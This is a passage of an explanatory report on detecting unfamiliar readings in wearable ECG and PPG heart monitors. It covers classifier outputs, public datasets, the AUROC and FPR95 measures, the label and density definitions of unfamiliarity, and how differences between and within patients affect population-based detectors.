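# Detecting unfamiliar sensor readings in wearable heart monitoring

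## How wearable heart monitors classify a signal

A wearable heart monitor is a sensor on the chest, wrist or finger that records the heartbeat during everyday life. A day of recording contains around 100,000 beats, more than a doctor can look through, so software analyzes the recording first. A classifier, usually a neural network, takes a short stretch of signal and assigns it one or more labels from a fixed list, such as "normal rhythm" or "atrial fibrillation". The classifier still produces label probabilities when a reading fits none of the labels, as with a disease missing from the list or noise from a loose electrode. Some systems therefore add a detector that scores how unlike the training data a reading is, so that the system can withhold the classifier's answer. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

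### From the skin to the window

Wearables use two kinds of sensor. The first records an electrocardiogram (ECG), the voltage the heart produces between electrodes on the skin. A hospital ECG combines the signals from its electrodes into twelve "leads", each a view of the heart from a different direction, while wearables use far fewer. In *Electrocardiography*, Cascino and Shea describe portable Holter monitors that record for 24 hours to 14 days, and newer adhesive patches that stay on the chest for up to two weeks.

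A watch can record an ECG too, but only on request. According to Innolitics' *K201525* (2020), a summary of the regulatory file on Apple's ECG app, the wearer touches the watch's crown with the opposite hand to close an electrical circuit through the body, and the app records for 30 seconds before classifying the rhythm. Apple (2020) compares the resulting single trace to lead I of a hospital ECG.

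The second sensor uses photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light on the skin and measures how much is reflected or passes through. The signal follows the volume of blood in the small vessels of the skin, which rises and falls with each heartbeat (Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues, 2025, *Machine-learning for photoplethysmography analysis*). PPG needs no action from the wearer, but a device may not check the heart rhythm continuously. According to the American College of Cardiology, the Apple Watch looks for an irregular rhythm about every two hours, checks more often once it finds one, and notifies the wearer if five or six checks within 48 hours are irregular. It can therefore miss a short episode between checks.

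The raw signal then goes through a filter. *Estimating critical values from electrocardiogram using a deep ordinal convolutional neural network*, a study of hospital ECGs, used a band-pass filter that kept frequencies between 0.5 and 50 Hz, which removes slow baseline drift and fast electrical noise. Electrode movement produces disturbances at the same frequencies as the heartbeat, so this kind of filter leaves many of them in.

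Next the software cuts the signal into windows. *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) uses ten-second windows, each resampled to 512 time steps and normalised to put all inputs on a common scale. One window every ten seconds makes 8,640 a day. The wrist PPG data that Moulaeifard and colleagues use come in longer, 25-second segments at 32 measurements a second, so each input to the classifier is a row of 800 numbers.

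### The parts of a heartbeat

Each normal heartbeat produces the same pattern on an ECG. It starts with the P wave, a small bump that marks the electrical activation of the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The QRS complex follows, a tall, narrow spike that appears as activation spreads through the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood to the lungs and body. Cascino and Shea give its normal duration as 0.07 to 0.10 seconds. The ST segment follows the spike and normally lies close to the baseline. The pattern ends with the T wave, a smooth hump that appears as the ventricles recover their resting charge.

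Five conditions come up repeatedly in research on unfamiliar heart readings, and each disturbs a different part of this sequence.

- In atrial fibrillation the atria fire very fast and without order. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference, gives as its hallmark narrow QRS complexes at irregular intervals with no distinct P waves.
- Ventricular tachycardia is a run of fast beats that start in the ventricles, with wide QRS complexes. StatPearls' *Ventricular Tachycardia* (2026) sets the minimum at three beats in a row at more than 100 a minute and attributes most sudden cardiac deaths in the United States to this rhythm. Mitchell, in *Ventricular Tachycardia (VT)*, puts the limit at 120 and adds that some experts use 100. Three beats at 120 a minute last a second and a half, a small part of a ten-second window.
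- In bundle branch block, one of the two main conduction paths into the ventricles fails. Activation takes a detour and the QRS complex widens to 0.12 seconds or more. Block of the right branch can be a harmless variant in some people.
- Myocardial infarction, a heart attack, often lifts the ST segment above the baseline, and an old one can leave an abnormally deep or wide Q wave, the first downward stroke of the QRS complex. Some healthy people also have a raised ST segment.
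- Hypertrophy is a thickening of the heart muscle. In the left ventricle it makes the QRS complex taller: one common criterion adds the heights of two waves from different chest leads and looks for a sum above 3.5 millivolts.

The sensor limits which of these a classifier can find. The hypertrophy criterion needs chest leads, which a watch doesn't have. PPG records the timing and shape of the pulse but no P wave or QRS complex, so its main use in rhythm monitoring is detecting atrial fibrillation, which makes the intervals between beats irregular.

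### Training and output

A classifier learns from labelled recordings. In *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Rajpurkar, Hannun and colleagues (2017) trained a well-known early network for patches on 64,121 recordings from 29,163 patients. Each recording lasted 30 seconds and came from a single-lead chest patch. Trained technicians marked where each rhythm began and ended, choosing from 14 classes: normal (sinus) rhythm, twelve arrhythmias and noise. The network outputs a probability for every class about once a second. Training gradually adjusts the network's internal weights so that the class the technicians marked gets a higher probability.

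A fair test keeps all recordings from one patient in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the network can score well by recognising patients it was trained on. The number of people in the test set matters as well as the number of segments. The PPG test set of Moulaeifard and colleagues has 15,377 segments, but they come from 24 people, only five of them without atrial fibrillation.

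The network's last layer produces one raw score per label, and a fixed formula turns the raw scores into probabilities. Rajpurkar and colleagues use the softmax function, which suits problems where exactly one label applies:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of label $i$. Suppose a classifier has three labels, normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and noise, and a window gets raw scores of 3, 1 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 (the missing hundredth is rounding). If a less familiar window scores −4, −6 and −7, each score is seven lower, but softmax returns the same probabilities because only the differences between scores matter. The probabilities always sum to one, so they cannot all be low.

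Ibrahim and colleagues use a sigmoid output instead, which treats each label as its own yes-or-no question:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_i}}$$

Using a separate sigmoid for each label suits diagnoses, since a patient can have an old infarction and a bundle branch block at once. The probabilities don't have to sum to one, so every label can be improbable. For example, the scores of the stranger window would give sigmoid probabilities of 0.02, 0.002 and 0.001. Someone has to choose a cut-off for each label.

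That looks like an answer of "none of these", but it isn't a dependable one. Nothing in ordinary training teaches the network to give low probabilities to diseases absent from its data, and a new disease that resembles an old one may well get the old one's label. If the list contains only diseases, an all-low output also reads as a clean bill of health. Ibrahim and colleagues make the general point that a fixed set of diagnostic outputs cannot name an omitted disease, however clean the recording. (High probabilities on such readings are a problem of their own, since a confident answer can still be wrong.)

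Designers can include a category for recordings that a classifier cannot otherwise label. The network built by Rajpurkar and colleagues has a noise class for recordings where the patch has come off the skin or interference hides the rhythm. This class does not help with a clean recording of a disease the network has no label for, such as ventricular fibrillation, hypertrophy or infarction. Apple's ECG app goes further and can return "inconclusive", which according to Apple may reflect an arrhythmia other than atrial fibrillation, a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator, or a poor electrical signal. One label thus covers several very different situations. In a clinical study that Apple cites, the app detected 98.3% of atrial fibrillation among the recordings it could classify, but it could not classify 12.2% of all recordings. Even with the "inconclusive" result available, Apple's *ECG app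 Instructions for Use* do not recommend the app for people who have other known arrhythmias.

### Three datasets

Much of the research on ECG classifiers and detectors relies on a few public datasets, which differ in how closely they match wearable recordings.

PTB-XL is the largest of the three datasets discussed here. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2022) describes the current version, which has 21,799 ten-second, twelve-lead recordings from 18,869 patients, made with clinical devices between 1989 and 1996. Its diagnoses fall into five groups: normal (9,514 recordings), myocardial infarction (5,469), ST/T changes (5,235), conduction disturbances (4,898, including bundle branch block), and hypertrophy (2,649). A recording can belong to more than one group. The dataset covers abnormal rhythms less thoroughly. The original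 paper of the same title (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) lists 1,514 recordings with atrial fibrillation and no label for ventricular tachycardia, so a classifier trained only on PTB-XL's labels cannot identify one of the most dangerous rhythms a monitor might record.

The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database (Moody and Mark, 2005) is much older and smaller. It contains 48 half-hour, two-channel recordings from 47 people who wore portable recorders between 1975 and 1979, with a label for each of about 110,000 beats. The compilers chose 25 of the recordings for their uncommon but clinically important arrhythmias, so the database overstates how often such rhythms occur.

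For the *Brno University of Technology ECG Quality Database (BUT QDB)*, Nemcova, Smisek and colleagues (2020) used a small single-lead device to make 18 recordings of 15 people during everyday activities, each lasting at least 24 hours. The labels grade signal quality and don't indicate disease. In class 1 every wave is clear, in class 2 only the QRS complexes are reliable, and in class 3 even those are lost and the signal is unusable.

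BUT QDB is closest to wearable use, followed by MIT-BIH and then PTB-XL, which contains brief twelve-lead recordings of patients at rest. Unfortunately, the less a dataset resembles wearable use, the wider its range of diagnoses. Ibrahim and colleagues try to make PTB-XL more like wearable data by adding recorded electrode-motion noise, at a severity they estimate from the unusable stretches of BUT QDB. This makes the recordings noisier, but the underlying heart signals still come from hospital patients lying still. None of the three datasets contains PPG.

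### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector gives each reading a single number, its score. Conventions vary, but in this report a higher score means a less familiar reading. The detector can be a separate model that runs before the classifier, or a calculation on the classifier's own outputs. It flags every reading that scores above a chosen threshold. A flag on a familiar reading is a false flag. A flag is not a diagnosis, and a flagged reading may still be medically important.

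Two measures of a detector's quality appear throughout the literature. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar reading scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. It doesn't require choosing a threshold, and a value of 0.5 is chance while 1 is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar readings that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar readings, so lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where "positive" means familiar.

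Suppose a detector gives twenty familiar readings the scores 1 through 20, and five unfamiliar readings the scores 8.5, 15.5, 18.5, 22 and 30. There are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar reading. The unfamiliar reading at 8.5 scores higher than eight familiar ones, the one at 15.5 scores higher than fifteen, the one at 18.5 scores higher than eighteen, and the last two score higher than all twenty. The unfamiliar reading therefore scores higher in 81 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81.

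The threshold must be 19 to accept 95% of the familiar readings. The detector then wrongly flags the familiar reading that scored 20, correctly flags the unfamiliar readings that scored 22 and 30, and accepts the other three unfamiliar readings. Its FPR95 is therefore three out of five, or 60%, even though it ranks four pairs in five correctly.

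## What makes a sensor reading unfamiliar

Computing an AUROC requires sorting the test readings into familiar and unfamiliar ones. Researchers define these categories either by the reading's true label or by how probable the signal is. The two definitions classify many readings the same way but differ on some that a wearable could produce on any ordinary day.

### Two definitions

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Time-Series Domain*, define unfamiliarity by the label. Let $\mathcal{Y}$ be the set of labels in the training data and $y$ the true label of a new reading. The reading is unfamiliar if

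$$y \notin \mathcal{Y}$$

The true label is the one a cardiologist with enough information would assign, regardless of what the classifier outputs. If a classifier's only labels are "normal rhythm" and "atrial fibrillation", every window of ventricular tachycardia is unfamiliar because its true label is not one of the two. A window of atrial fibrillation is still familiar, even if the trace looks odd.

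The other definition ignores labels. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, start from the probability density $p(x)$ of a signal $x$ among normal readings, which is high where such readings crowd together and low where they are sparse. They call a reading an anomaly if

$$p(x) \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold low enough that normal readings rarely fall below it. The same formula defines an unfamiliar reading if $p$ describes the classifier's training data, diseases included.

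Many papers mix the probability and label definitions. Belkhouja and colleagues introduce their task as finding data "not generated from the same distribution as training data", which sounds like the probability definition, but then use labels in their formal setup. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask which of two distributions a reading came from, but their formal setup also requires unfamiliar readings to have labels outside the training set. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) recommends defining "distribution" by labels for most tasks. It makes an exception for high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, where a cautious model should reject anything that deviates from its training inputs. Heart monitoring seems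 to be another exception, although most of the methods it borrows come from work that uses the label definition.

Suppose a patient with atrial fibrillation switches to a chest patch from another manufacturer. The new patch has different electrode spacing and a different filter, so it records waves with heights and widths that no training recording has. The reading is familiar under the label definition, because atrial fibrillation is on the classifier's list, but unfamiliar under the probability definition. If a detector flags the reading, that counts as a false flag only under the label definition, so two studies using different definitions could report different false-flag rates for the same detector on the same data.

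A recording can also be unfamiliar by label, because its diagnosis was left out of the training data, but still fairly probable as a signal. Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters*, trained detectors on PTB-XL, leaving out one group of diagnoses at a time. Infarction and ST/T changes were harder to detect as unseen than hypertrophy and conduction disturbances. The researchers suggest that this is because hypertrophy and conduction disturbances often alter the ST segment and T wave too, so the training data still contain shapes similar to those of the missing disease. In their 2026 follow-up, Ibrahim and colleagues still find this explanation plausible, but they have not established which shared features remain in the training data.

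Neither definition is easy to apply. The label definition requires the true diagnosis, which a monitor does not have when a reading arrives. The probability definition requires a density over many values (6,144 for a twelve-lead window with 512 time steps). Nobody knows the true density, so detectors have to estimate it or use a substitute.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density estimate leaves a problem, because density depends on how the data are represented. For example, suppose resting heart rates in the training data follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 beats a minute and a standard deviation of 12, and a detector accepts the densest region that holds 95% of them. In beats per minute, that region runs from about 46.5 to 93.5. If the same data are expressed as the time between beats, which is 60 divided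 by the rate, the densest 95% runs from about 0.61 to 1.22 seconds, or 49 to 99 beats a minute. A detector using beats per minute would therefore accept a patient at 48 beats a minute and flag one at 96 as unfamiliar, while a detector using seconds would do the opposite. This happens because the conversion moves fast rates closer together, which raises their density, and slow rates farther apart, which lowers it.

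Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, a reversible change of representation can give every point the same probability density, which leaves no low-density readings to flag. They conclude that density-based methods need explicit assumptions about what should count as unusual. For heart signals, whether a reading is improbable depends on the filter, the scaling and the features. Defining unfamiliar readings by probability avoids the arbitrariness of labels, but these choices are somewhat arbitrary too.

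### Three kinds of unfamiliar reading

An unseen condition is a disease or rhythm with no label in the training data, such as ventricular tachycardia for a classifier trained on PTB-XL. Researchers call this semantic shift. Yang and colleagues note that a change in the distribution of labels also changes the distribution of signals, so a new disease might be detectable from the signal alone. The infarction example suggests that the change in the signal can be small.

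In covariate shift, the heart condition is a known one, but the signal looks different because the recording conditions have changed. *TS-OOD* (Gungor, Rios and colleagues, 2025) lists noise and acquisition settings as typical causes. *ADAPTOOD* (Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds differences in population and sensor, and changes of context such as rest, exercise or surgery. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag these readings. Yang and colleagues point out that most applications expect a classifier to cope with covariate shift, and that a detector that rejects such readings works against that goal.

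An unusable signal is too corrupted for anyone to read the heartbeat. Ibrahim and colleagues name unusable signals and unseen diseases as the two typical forms of unfamiliar data in everyday ECG monitoring. For BUT QDB, they count a ten-second window as unusable if even one second of it has the worst quality grade. The label definition handles these signals badly because the patient still has a heart rhythm, and that rhythm may well be on the list.

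These kinds of difference often occur together. Vavaroutas and colleagues give the example of a model trained on young adults that then receives recordings of elderly patients from a different device. If those patients also have a disease that is more common in old age, there is no simple way to tell which difference made the signal look unfamiliar.

This makes detectors hard to test. Gungor and colleagues criticise earlier studies for taking their "unseen" classes from different datasets, since a brain signal is easy to tell from a heart signal. They prefer to split the classes of a single dataset, training on half and treating the rest as unseen. Lunardi and colleagues object that this split assumes identical sensing conditions, which real deployments don't have. Both criticisms seem right to a degree. A detector can do well on a cross-dataset test by detecting differences in equipment,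 but a test within one dataset gives little evidence of how it will perform on new equipment.

Preparing the data can also reveal which signals are unfamiliar. When a signal from another dataset is too short or has too few channels, Belkhouja and colleagues fill the gap with zeros. A detector could in principle separate such signals by the zeros alone.

### Anomaly, disease and uncertainty

Belkhouja and colleagues use the example of a runner to distinguish anomalies from unfamiliar readings. In their example, a system recognises four activities from motion data: running, standing, walking and swimming. A runner who stumbles is still running, though irregularly, so the reading is an anomaly. If the runner slips and falls, none of the four labels fits, so the reading is unfamiliar.

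This distinction is helpful, but it depends on how someone chose the labels, so it can shift even when the runner's movements stay the same. Adding "falling" to the list, along with some recorded falls, makes the fall familiar, while replacing "running" with "steady running" leaves the stumble without a label.

Heart datasets have the same problem. For a 2017 competition, PhysioNet, which hosts public medical recordings, released 8,528 single-lead recordings from a handheld AliveCor device. *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation Using 1D Convolutional Neural Network* lists the labels as normal rhythm (5,154 recordings), atrial fibrillation (771), other rhythm (2,557) and noisy (46). By the label definition, almost nothing can be unfamiliar to a classifier trained on these four labels, because any readable rhythm is normal, atrial fibrillation or something else, and an unreadable one is noisy.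 But a rare rhythm absent from the 2,557 "other" recordings could still produce a very improbable signal, and the classifier would not have been trained on that rhythm. The probability definition is clearly more useful here. A 2026 study, *Single-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Classification Based on Peak-Enhanced Attention Network*, still uses the same four labels.

Belkhouja and colleagues also use "anomaly" more narrowly than the review they cite, by Ruff and colleagues. They attribute anomalies to covariate shift alone, while the review also covers semantic anomalies, such as a dog among pictures of cats, and contextual anomalies, which are ordinary values in the wrong setting. For example, a heart rate of 150 is normal for someone running but alarming for someone asleep. If the training data include exercise, the sleeper's window may be familiar, and a classifier that receives one window at a time,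 with no information about movement or time of day, cannot distinguish it from the runner's.

Unfamiliarity is also different from disease. Some anomaly detectors learn only from healthy recordings, so they should flag any departure from health, including well-known diseases. When a detector screens recordings for a diagnostic classifier, Ibrahim and colleagues count both healthy recordings and the trained diseases as familiar, because the classifier should receive them. Fewer than half of the recordings in PTB-XL are labeled "normal", so a model trained on them learns a lot about illness. A detector that screens recordings for such a model should therefore not flag a typical old infarction.

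Healthy people can also produce unfamiliar readings. Someone jogging with a new watch may produce signals unlike anything in a hospital dataset. A reading from a person with harmless right bundle branch block is unfamiliar by label if the classifier was trained without conduction disturbances. Ruff and colleagues warn that in biomedical data, healthy people often differ from each other as much as they differ from patients, or more. Whether a reading is flagged is therefore not evidence of whether the person is ill.

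Classifier uncertainty also differs from unfamiliarity because it concerns which of the trained labels fits a window. A familiar window can fall on the border between two labels, as when early beats make a normal rhythm irregular enough to resemble atrial fibrillation. The classifier may then give both labels similar probabilities, even though it was trained on many similar windows.

A classifier can also seem certain about an unfamiliar reading. One way to measure uncertainty is to run several versions of a classifier and see how much they disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this score is zero whenever all the versions give the same probabilities, even if the input is unfamiliar. If five networks all give a probability of 0.97 for atrial fibrillation on a window of ventricular tachycardia, the score is zero even though all five are wrong.

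### Hard cases

The cases below assume a classifier that was trained on clinical recordings of patients at rest and has labels for normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and a few other conditions.

In **a paced rhythm**, a pacemaker triggers heartbeats with small electrical pulses. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) standard set of heartbeat classes includes one for paced or unknown beats. However, *Patient-Specific Deep Architectural Model for ECG Classification* reports that the AAMI also recommends leaving the four MIT-BIH records with paced beats out of evaluations, and the study drops the class altogether. *Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Heartbeat Classification* (2025) describes the same exclusion as general practice. In *A Crowdsourced AI Framework for Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, researchers also removed recordings with pacemaker signals from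 the AliveCor data they used to rank algorithms. Many classifiers therefore have no label for a rhythm that is fairly common among heart patients.

The signal from a paced heart is usually improbable too, but this depends on the filter. The AliveCor recordings from the 2017 competition keep only frequencies between 0.5 and 40 Hz. Such a filter removes most of a pacing pulse, which lasts about a millisecond, and can leave a wide QRS complex that looks a lot like bundle branch block. Asking users about pacemakers during device setup is a simple remedy that doesn't require a detector.

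A reading can show a known arrhythmia together with one the classifier wasn't trained to recognize. For example, a patient with atrial fibrillation may have a short run of ventricular tachycardia, for which the classifier has no label. Belkhouja and colleagues assume one true label per reading in their definition, but this reading has two. Ibrahim and colleagues work with recordings that can have several diagnoses, and they treat a recording as unfamiliar if at least one of its diagnoses was absent from the training data. When they test the whole system, they count only rejection as correct for such a recording.

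That seems too strict for practical use, because "atrial fibrillation" would be a true and useful answer, if incomplete. It would be better to keep the answer, mark it as incomplete and send the window for review. The probability-based result depends on how much of the window the fast beats take up, since a run of only three beats may hardly change a score averaged over the whole window.

If an electrode comes loose while the patient is in atrial fibrillation, the reading is familiar under the label definition because the true label is on the list, even though nobody could read the signal. The probability definition is more sensible here.

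A strange-looking signal can be a clean recording of an abnormal rhythm. BUT QDB's worst quality grade is for signals without detectable QRS complexes, and ventricular fibrillation has none even in a perfect recording. A quality check based on that rule alone could discard a clean recording of a cardiac arrest. In *ECG signal quality during arrhythmia and its application to false alarm reduction*, Behar and colleagues studied signal quality during abnormal rhythms, using more than 33,000 ten-second segments graded by hand. According to *Identification of Transient Noise to Reduce False Detections*, they concluded that quality assessment should be specific to the rhythm.

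Noise can also look like an arrhythmia. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, a study of intensive care patients, describes an electrode failure that disturbed six of seven available leads and set off a false alarm for ventricular tachycardia. Poor signal quality accompanied only 9.3% of false arrhythmia alarms in the study. The safest response to an unreadable signal is to ask for a new recording quickly and treat the gap as missing data rather than a normal result.

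**Exercise.** A healthy person out running has a normal rhythm at a high rate, with a good deal of motion noise. The label is familiar if "normal rhythm" covers fast rates, as it does when the label describes where the beat starts. The signal is improbable for a model trained at rest. A motion sensor would help, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest accelerometer data as a way to tell movement noise from a change in the heart itself. The monitor could then wait for the wearer to rest before it reports a rhythm, unless there are other signs of trouble. (Chest pain during exercise should not wait for a better recording.)

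**A familiar rhythm from a new device.** Every window from the new patch has the same unfamiliar feature, so a detector that reacts to it could flag the wearer's readings all day without providing any information about the patient. The manufacturer should test the classifier on labelled recordings from the new device before release, and retrain it if it does badly. If it does well, there is little reason to withhold its answers, even though the signals are still improbable under the original training data. Some researchers would go further and design the detector to flag likely errors instead of unfamiliar readings.

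The table applies to a classifier that has no label for paced beats and no catch-all label such as "other". Its probability verdicts should usually hold, but they depend on the filter and the chosen representation.

| Case | By label | By probability | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical trace of a trained disease | Familiar | Familiar | Classify and report it |
| Unseen infarction that resembles trained ST/T changes | Unfamiliar | Often familiar | Don't rely on the detector; investigate symptoms even without a flag |
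| Paced rhythm | Unfamiliar | Usually unfamiliar, less so after heavy filtering | Ask about pacemakers at setup; use a suitable classifier or a human reader |
| Atrial fibrillation with a run of untrained ventricular tachycardia | Unclear for a single label; unfamiliar if any untrained diagnosis counts | Depends on the length of the run | Keep the known label, mark it incomplete and review urgently |
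| Loose electrode during atrial fibrillation | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Fix the electrode and record again; don't log the gap as normal |
| Exercise, with a model trained at rest | Familiar if "normal" covers fast rates | Unfamiliar | Check the motion sensor and repeat at rest, unless there are symptoms |
| Atrial fibrillation from a new device | Familiar | Often unfamiliar | Validate the classifier on the device before release |

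## Why one patient's event can look unfamiliar

A wearable monitors one person, but its classifier is trained on data from many people. A detector that compares the wearer's readings with that data may flag their everyday readings as unfamiliar because nothing in the data resembles them. It may also miss a reading that signals trouble for the wearer because the same reading is normal for someone else.

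### An average over patients

Suppose the training data come from $N$ patients who each contribute the same number of readings, and let $p(x \mid \text{patient } i)$ be the distribution of readings from patient $i$. The training distribution is the average of these:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(x \mid \text{patient } i)$$

The distribution of the training data is a mixture, which is an average of the training patients' individual distributions. A new patient's distribution is not included in that average, so the density at their usual readings is high only if enough training patients often produce similar ones. If none of them do, each training patient's density at those readings is close to zero, and so is the average.

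A single similar patient in the training data raises the density only slightly, because that patient's term has a weight of only $1/N$. For example, the resting heart rates of 1,000 people in a training set might together follow a bell curve with a mean of 65 beats a minute and a standard deviation (SD) of 10, while one of those people has a mean of 95 and an SD of 4. That person's own density peaks at about 0.1, which adds 0.0001 to the mixture. The mixture's density at 65 is about 0.04, or 400 times that contribution. Collecting data from more patients fills gaps in the training data, but a rare kind of patient still has a low density even in a very large dataset.

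The mixture also doesn't record which patient produced each reading. If a patient whose readings are usually around 48 has a reading of 66, the density at 66 is high because many other people have readings near it. A detector that only estimates $p(x)$ therefore cannot detect that the reading is new for this patient.

Heart rate is a single number, so most people have a heart rate close to that of many others. The shape of a heartbeat has more features, so close matches are rarer. Suppose ten independent features describe the shape, and a random training patient resembles the new patient on any one of them with probability 0.3. The probability of a match on all ten is $0.3^{10}$, about six in a million. A dataset the size of PTB-XL, with 18,869 patients, would contain about 0.1 such patients on average. Real features are correlated, so matches are less rare than that, but a patient can still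 be fairly ordinary on every feature and have no close match in the training data.

### Variation between people and within one person

The variance of the pooled readings splits into two parts. If patient $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mu_i)}_{\text{between patients}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}(\sigma_i^2)}_{\text{within a patient}}$$

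In the example, the total variance is $10^2 = 100$. If individual patients typically vary with an SD of 4, the within-patient variance is 16 and the between-patient variance is 84. Most of the total variance then comes from differences between patients, so it is a poor guide to how much any one patient varies.

A reading $x$ is $(x-65)/10$ SD from the population norm and $(x-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$ SD from the patient's own norm. The patient who usually sits at 95 is 3 SD from the population norm on an ordinary day. When the patient who usually sits at 48, with an SD of 3, rises to 66, that reading is only 0.1 SD from the population norm but 6 SD from their own.

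A simple detector might accept readings within the middle 95% of the population, from 45.4 to 84.6 beats a minute. It flags 5% of readings on average, but very unevenly across patients. It flags more than 99% of ordinary readings from the patient at 95. It also flags about 19% of ordinary readings from the patient at 48, but accepts the reading of 66.

| For the patient | For the model | Example | Result |
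|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Familiar | A patient who usually sits at 65 reads 66 | Accepted, correctly |
| Usual | Unfamiliar | A patient who usually sits at 95 reads 95 | Flagged all day, though nothing has changed |
| Unusual | Familiar | A patient who usually sits at 48 reads 66 | Accepted, though the change may matter |
| Unusual | Unfamiliar | A patient who usually sits at 48 reads 110 | Flagged, 4.5 SD from the population and about 21 SD from the patient's norm |

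How unusual a reading is for a patient doesn't show whether the patient is ill. A resting rate of 95 may deserve a doctor's attention even if it has been there for years, and a patient with permanent atrial fibrillation has an irregular pulse every day. An unusual rise from 48 to 66 could follow a strong coffee.

Wearable data suggest that the example is realistic. *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate* (Quer, Gouda and colleagues, 2020) covers nearly 33 million daily values from 92,457 US adults who wore Fitbit wrist trackers. The mean was 65.5 beats a minute, with an SD of 7.7. Individual averages ranged from 39.7 to 108.6, which includes the patients at 48 and 95. A typical person's daily value varied over time with an SD of only 3.03.

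Squaring these figures gives a variance of about 59 between people and 9 within a person, so differences between people make up roughly 87% of the total. (If the 7.7 describes all daily values instead of people's averages, the share is about 84%.)

Sorting people into groups barely narrows the range of their averages. Quer and colleagues found that sex and age together explained 6% of the differences between people's averages, and that adding body-mass index and sleep duration raised this to at most 10%. If a detector compared a 60-year-old woman only with other women her age, the averages within that group would still vary almost as much as those of the whole population.

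Quer and colleagues also counted unusual rises, which they defined as at least three consecutive measurements, within five days, that were more than 2 SD above the average of the person's previous 20. The median person had three such episodes over a period of up to two years. For a typical person, 2 SD is about 6 beats a minute. That would take someone from the population average to about 0.7 population SD above it, which no population threshold would pick up. The researchers had no clinical records, so it is unclear how many of the episodes were caused by illness rather than something else, such as a late night.

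In *Testing the Impact of Intensive, Longitudinal Sampling on Assessments of Statistical Power*, Soltani, Viswanath and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in heart rates that a smart ring recorded during sleep. They calculated an SD for each of 16,010 people with complete data for May 2020, and another for all the values pooled. The pooled SD was at about the 99th percentile of the individual ones, so nearly everyone varied less than the population did. They then tried to detect the small difference between weekend and weekday nights. This took 40 times fewer pairs of nights when both nights came from the same person than when they came from different people.

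Both studies use one value per day, taken at rest or during sleep. A classifier receives ten-second windows from the whole day, and someone whose heart rate is 48 in bed may reach 130 on the stairs. The share of variance within a person is therefore larger for windows than for daily values, probably by a lot. The population detector can still miss an event at rest, because the wide range over the whole day can make the event even harder to detect.

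### The index of individuality

Laboratory medicine has dealt with the same problem for decades. A blood test result usually comes with a reference interval, the range that covers 95% of healthy people. *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* (Coskun, 2024) describes how each person's values fluctuate around a set point that differs from person to person. The reference interval includes variation both within and between people, so it is wider than a typical person's own range.

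Eugene Harris proposed a measure of this in 1974, the index of individuality. *The index of individuality is often a misinterpreted quantity characteristic* (1999) gives the formula as

$$\text{index} = \frac{\sqrt{CV_A^2 + CV_I^2}}{CV_G}$$

where each $CV$ is a coefficient of variation, meaning a standard deviation divided by the mean. $CV_A$ describes measurement error, $CV_I$ the variation within a person and $CV_G$ the variation between people. By convention, population intervals are more useful when the index is above 1.4 than when it is below 0.6.

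For the Fitbit data, the index is roughly 3.03 / 7.7, or 0.39, because the mean cancels and the variation within a person already includes the device's error. Resting heart rate is therefore a highly individual quantity by Harris's measure. (Some publications turn the fraction upside down. *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation*, a veterinary review, recommends the inverted form, in which values above 1.67 mean high individuality. Resting heart rate would score about 2.5.)

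According to the 1999 paper, the index does not imply that population thresholds are useless for such a quantity. If an illness shifts everyone's value by the same absolute amount and each person has one test, the index does not affect the share of people whose result falls outside the limits. Suppose a fever adds 18 beats a minute to everyone in the example population. The mean rises to 83, and a population detector would catch the roughly 44% of people who are now above the upper limit of 84.6. That share depends only on the total SD of 10, not on how the variation divides between and within people.

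The index matters when someone repeats the test to confirm a result. With a low index, the second result will be close to the first and add no information, according to the same paper. With a high index, repetition removes some false positives, but also some true ones. This finding is especially relevant to a wearable, which repeats its test thousands of times a day. Requiring several flags in a row is a sensible defence against brief noise, but five independent readings in a row from the patient who sits at 95 would still all be flagged about 98% of the time, and the patient who rises from 48 to 66 would be accepted every time. Distinguishing these two cases requires comparing each patient's readings with their own earlier ones.

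### Three ways an event can fall outside the training data

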